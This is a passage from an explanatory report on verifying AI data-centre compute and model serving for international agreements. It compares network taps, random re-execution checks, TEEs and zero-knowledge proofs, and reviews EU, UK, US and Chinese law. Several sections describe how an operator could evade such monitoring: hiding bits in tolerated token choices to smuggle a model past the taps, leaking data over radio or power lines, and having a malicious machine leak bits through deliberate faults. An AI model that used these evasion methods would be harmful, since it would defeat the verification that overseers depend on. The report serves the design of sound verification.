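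Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues describe the taps in more detail in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). Their device also removes signals hidden in the timing and headers of network packets, which a later rerun could not reveal. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

When the device needs a random number that neither side controls, it uses a coin-flip protocol. In the usual version, each side publishes the hash of a secret number, and then both reveal their numbers and combine them. The hashes prevent either side from changing its number after seeing the other's. With toy values of 62 and 75, they could add the numbers and keep the last two digits, which gives 37.

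An operator might also try to bypass the taps by sending data through radio waves or power lines. Cankaya considers it realistic to limit such channels to less than a kilobit per second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, copying the 140 GB model would take about 35 years. But a secret model's answers are much smaller, and at 16 bits per token, the same channel could carry about 60 tokens per second.

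The hospital might object to the storage step, since some customers pay for a service that deletes their prompts immediately. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping data for only a few days, or having the inspector choose a random sample from the hashes and the operator store only that sample. Cankaya prefers longer storage because better software might later find violations that the first check missed. For medical notes, a short period seems more reasonable, even though it leaves less time for such rechecks.

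### How many records to check

If 1% of the records are false and a check always detects a false record, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs answers about 17 billion requests a day, so 300 checks would cover about one request in 57 million.

A treaty might need a limit stricter than 1%. If all requests take equal work, 1% of this fleet's work would keep 2,000 GPUs busy, which counts as large-scale under Baker and colleagues' definition. With 3,000 checks, the inspector has a 95% chance of finding at least one false record if 0.1% of the records, equivalent to the work of 200 GPUs, are false.

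Long violations are easier to catch. At 300 checks a day, the chance of detecting a 0.1% share is 26% after one day and 99.99% after 30 days. A violation that lasts a single afternoon would probably go undetected.

Random checks work well against a state that wants to keep its cheating secret because, as Cankaya notes, one failed check can expose the cheating. As with EigenAI's deposits, the expected penalty has to outweigh the gain from cheating, and that penalty is lower if the state can plausibly blame a malfunction.

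### Why unexplained differences matter

If an honest operator's reruns fail to match 1% of the time because of numerical nondeterminism, an inspector who makes 300 checks has a 95% chance of finding at least one mismatch. The inspector would have the same chance if the operator had falsified 1% of its records. Even if only one honest rerun in 10,000 fails to match, an inspector making 300 checks a day will find about 11 mismatches a year.

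The agreement may collapse over software bugs if the inspector treats every mismatch as a violation, but an operator can hide cheating among the mismatches if the inspector dismisses them all. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch, including how much more the operator must disclose at each stage. The sealed facility needs a similar limit, because a malicious machine inside could leak one bit of secret information each time it deliberately caused a fault.

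Tolerating differences also lets an operator smuggle data out. Suppose the inspector accepts either of two tokens at 1% of positions, and each of the 17 billion daily answers has 500 tokens. The operator could hide one bit in each choice between two tokens, or about 85 billion bits (10.6 GB) a day. At that rate, it could copy a 140 GB model past the taps in two weeks.

The proposals deal with this in different ways:

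- **Baker and colleagues** would either remove each source of variation or model it statistically. To remove it, the operator would record random seeds, keep whole batches for reruns and use integer arithmetic with agreed rules for rounding and overflow. Repeating a calculation can deal with rare hardware errors. Statistical modelling lets the operator change less, but it works only if cheating causes larger differences than honest variation does.
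- **Cankaya** would require identical bits, with the operator keeping its usual software and recording the settings and batch sizes needed for an exact rerun.
- **Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible***, would make training itself repeatable. Their June 2026 paper reports that this added 1.6% to 8.2% to the running time for a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs. With tensor parallelism, however, current repeatable settings reduce the bandwidth between GPUs by 64% to 89%, so the plan depends on new software.

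Cankaya's approach seems best suited to a treaty, because it leaves an operator no tolerance to exploit and doesn't slow the service. But it requires a detailed understanding of every chip involved. An agreement with China would probably have to cover Chinese chips, which Cankaya's emulator doesn't.

### Which foundation to build on

An inspector could base its checks on the chip makers' TEEs, on independent recording and re-execution, or on zero-knowledge proofs.

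| | Chip makers' TEEs | Recording and re-execution | Zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the inspector has to trust | The chip maker, its suppliers and the people guarding the servers | Its own computers, optical parts that both sides can inspect, and the guards | The cryptography and the program that checks the proofs |
| Cost | A few per cent of throughput on suitable chips; about $120 billion to replace 4 million unsuitable GPUs | Cankaya's target is under 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally under 1% | About 40 to 95 times ordinary computation for each answer proved |
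| Readiness | On sale, but vulnerable to the machine's owner | Many parts exist, but nobody has built the whole system | Available for some models' answers, but not for large training runs |
| Evidence of undeclared work | Only if the chips keep a secure count | Only if the work sends data through the taps | None |

Only a few companies make AI chips, which is a serious objection to relying on their TEEs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that an international agreement can't depend on one company's supply chain. A Chinese inspector who relied on NVIDIA's signatures would have to believe that the US government could not force NVIDIA to sign a false certificate. An American inspector would have the same problem with a Chinese manufacturer.

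Inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips and scan them layer by layer, as Baker and colleagues suggest. But Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, and the change was almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Designing new chips that inspectors could trust would take six to ten years, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.

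Recording and re-execution does not need a chip that both sides trust, because each side relies on its own computers and compares the results. The physical demands are much greater, though, since someone has to guard the cables, control who enters and keep the sealed facility from leaking. Cankaya's paper is a draft design. Baker and colleagues expect an operator to be able to get around such systems until much more research and testing has been done.

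Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for the sealed facility, since the inspector's equipment would never handle secret data. Proving only a sample of answers also reduces the computing power required. Cankaya estimates that 100 GPUs, or 0.05% of the example fleet, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a model with 13 billion weights. If all of them passed, the inspector could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the answers were false.

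This estimate assumes that the proof matches the model in service, but current integer-based proofs often don't. Cankaya considers it an unsolved problem to emulate floating-point rounding exactly inside a proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a proof of concept that checks the real floating-point arithmetic is possible within about three years, but their design covers only the initial training of models that don't use mixture-of-experts. The design also uses network taps, because proofs can't reveal work that was left out of them.

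In September 2026, *Beyond Training* estimated that proofs of inference were roughly five to ten years away. That already looks too pessimistic, since FlashProve and Sable were proving answers from much larger models two months later. But the paper also warned that none of the 20 mechanisms it examined was adequate against a highly capable state running its own models, and that is still true.

TEEs are more useful to a domestic regulator, which may be willing to trust the chip maker because the chip maker is not the company under inspection. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a prototype that lets a regulator examine an AI agent before release. For each prompt, the system lists the relevant regulations, the expected tool calls and the permitted operating system calls. It then records every action in a signed log that the regulator can check. The prototype added less than 1%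 overhead. A company that owned the servers could still attack the hardware, so a regulator would do better to run such a system in a neutral building.

### What the law requires

No law or official scheme in force in December 2026 appears to require a provider to attest the models it serves.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. *Beyond Training* notes that this threshold does not apply to the computation used to serve the model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that regulators rely on developers to report their training figures. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) links the Act and the EU's digital resilience rules for financial companies to a need to protect data during processing. But it found no official guidance on what attestation evidence a company should provide. *Computational Compliance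 for AI Regulation* (2026) lists remote attestation of an AI system's components as an open research problem.

The UK AI Security Institute has come closer to using attestation officially. Baker and colleagues report that the institute ran a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined in which hardware protections kept safety evaluations confidential. The pilot created no legal duty for other companies.

According to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, let alone attest their models. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026, but it says only that each "should" have four layers of controls and audits. Nothing in the accord legally compels the companies to act, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact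 Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*.

Lee and Hedlin report that China's internet regulator has gone further by requiring safety tests and a way to trace models. Attestation could help companies meet the tracing requirement, but they do not mention a requirement for hardware-signed evidence.

There is no international scheme either. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither arrangement includes any means of verification. In November, the two presidents agreed that humans should take part in any military decisions that involve AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.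 That month, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argued that better verification could let the two countries cooperate on more cross-border risks.
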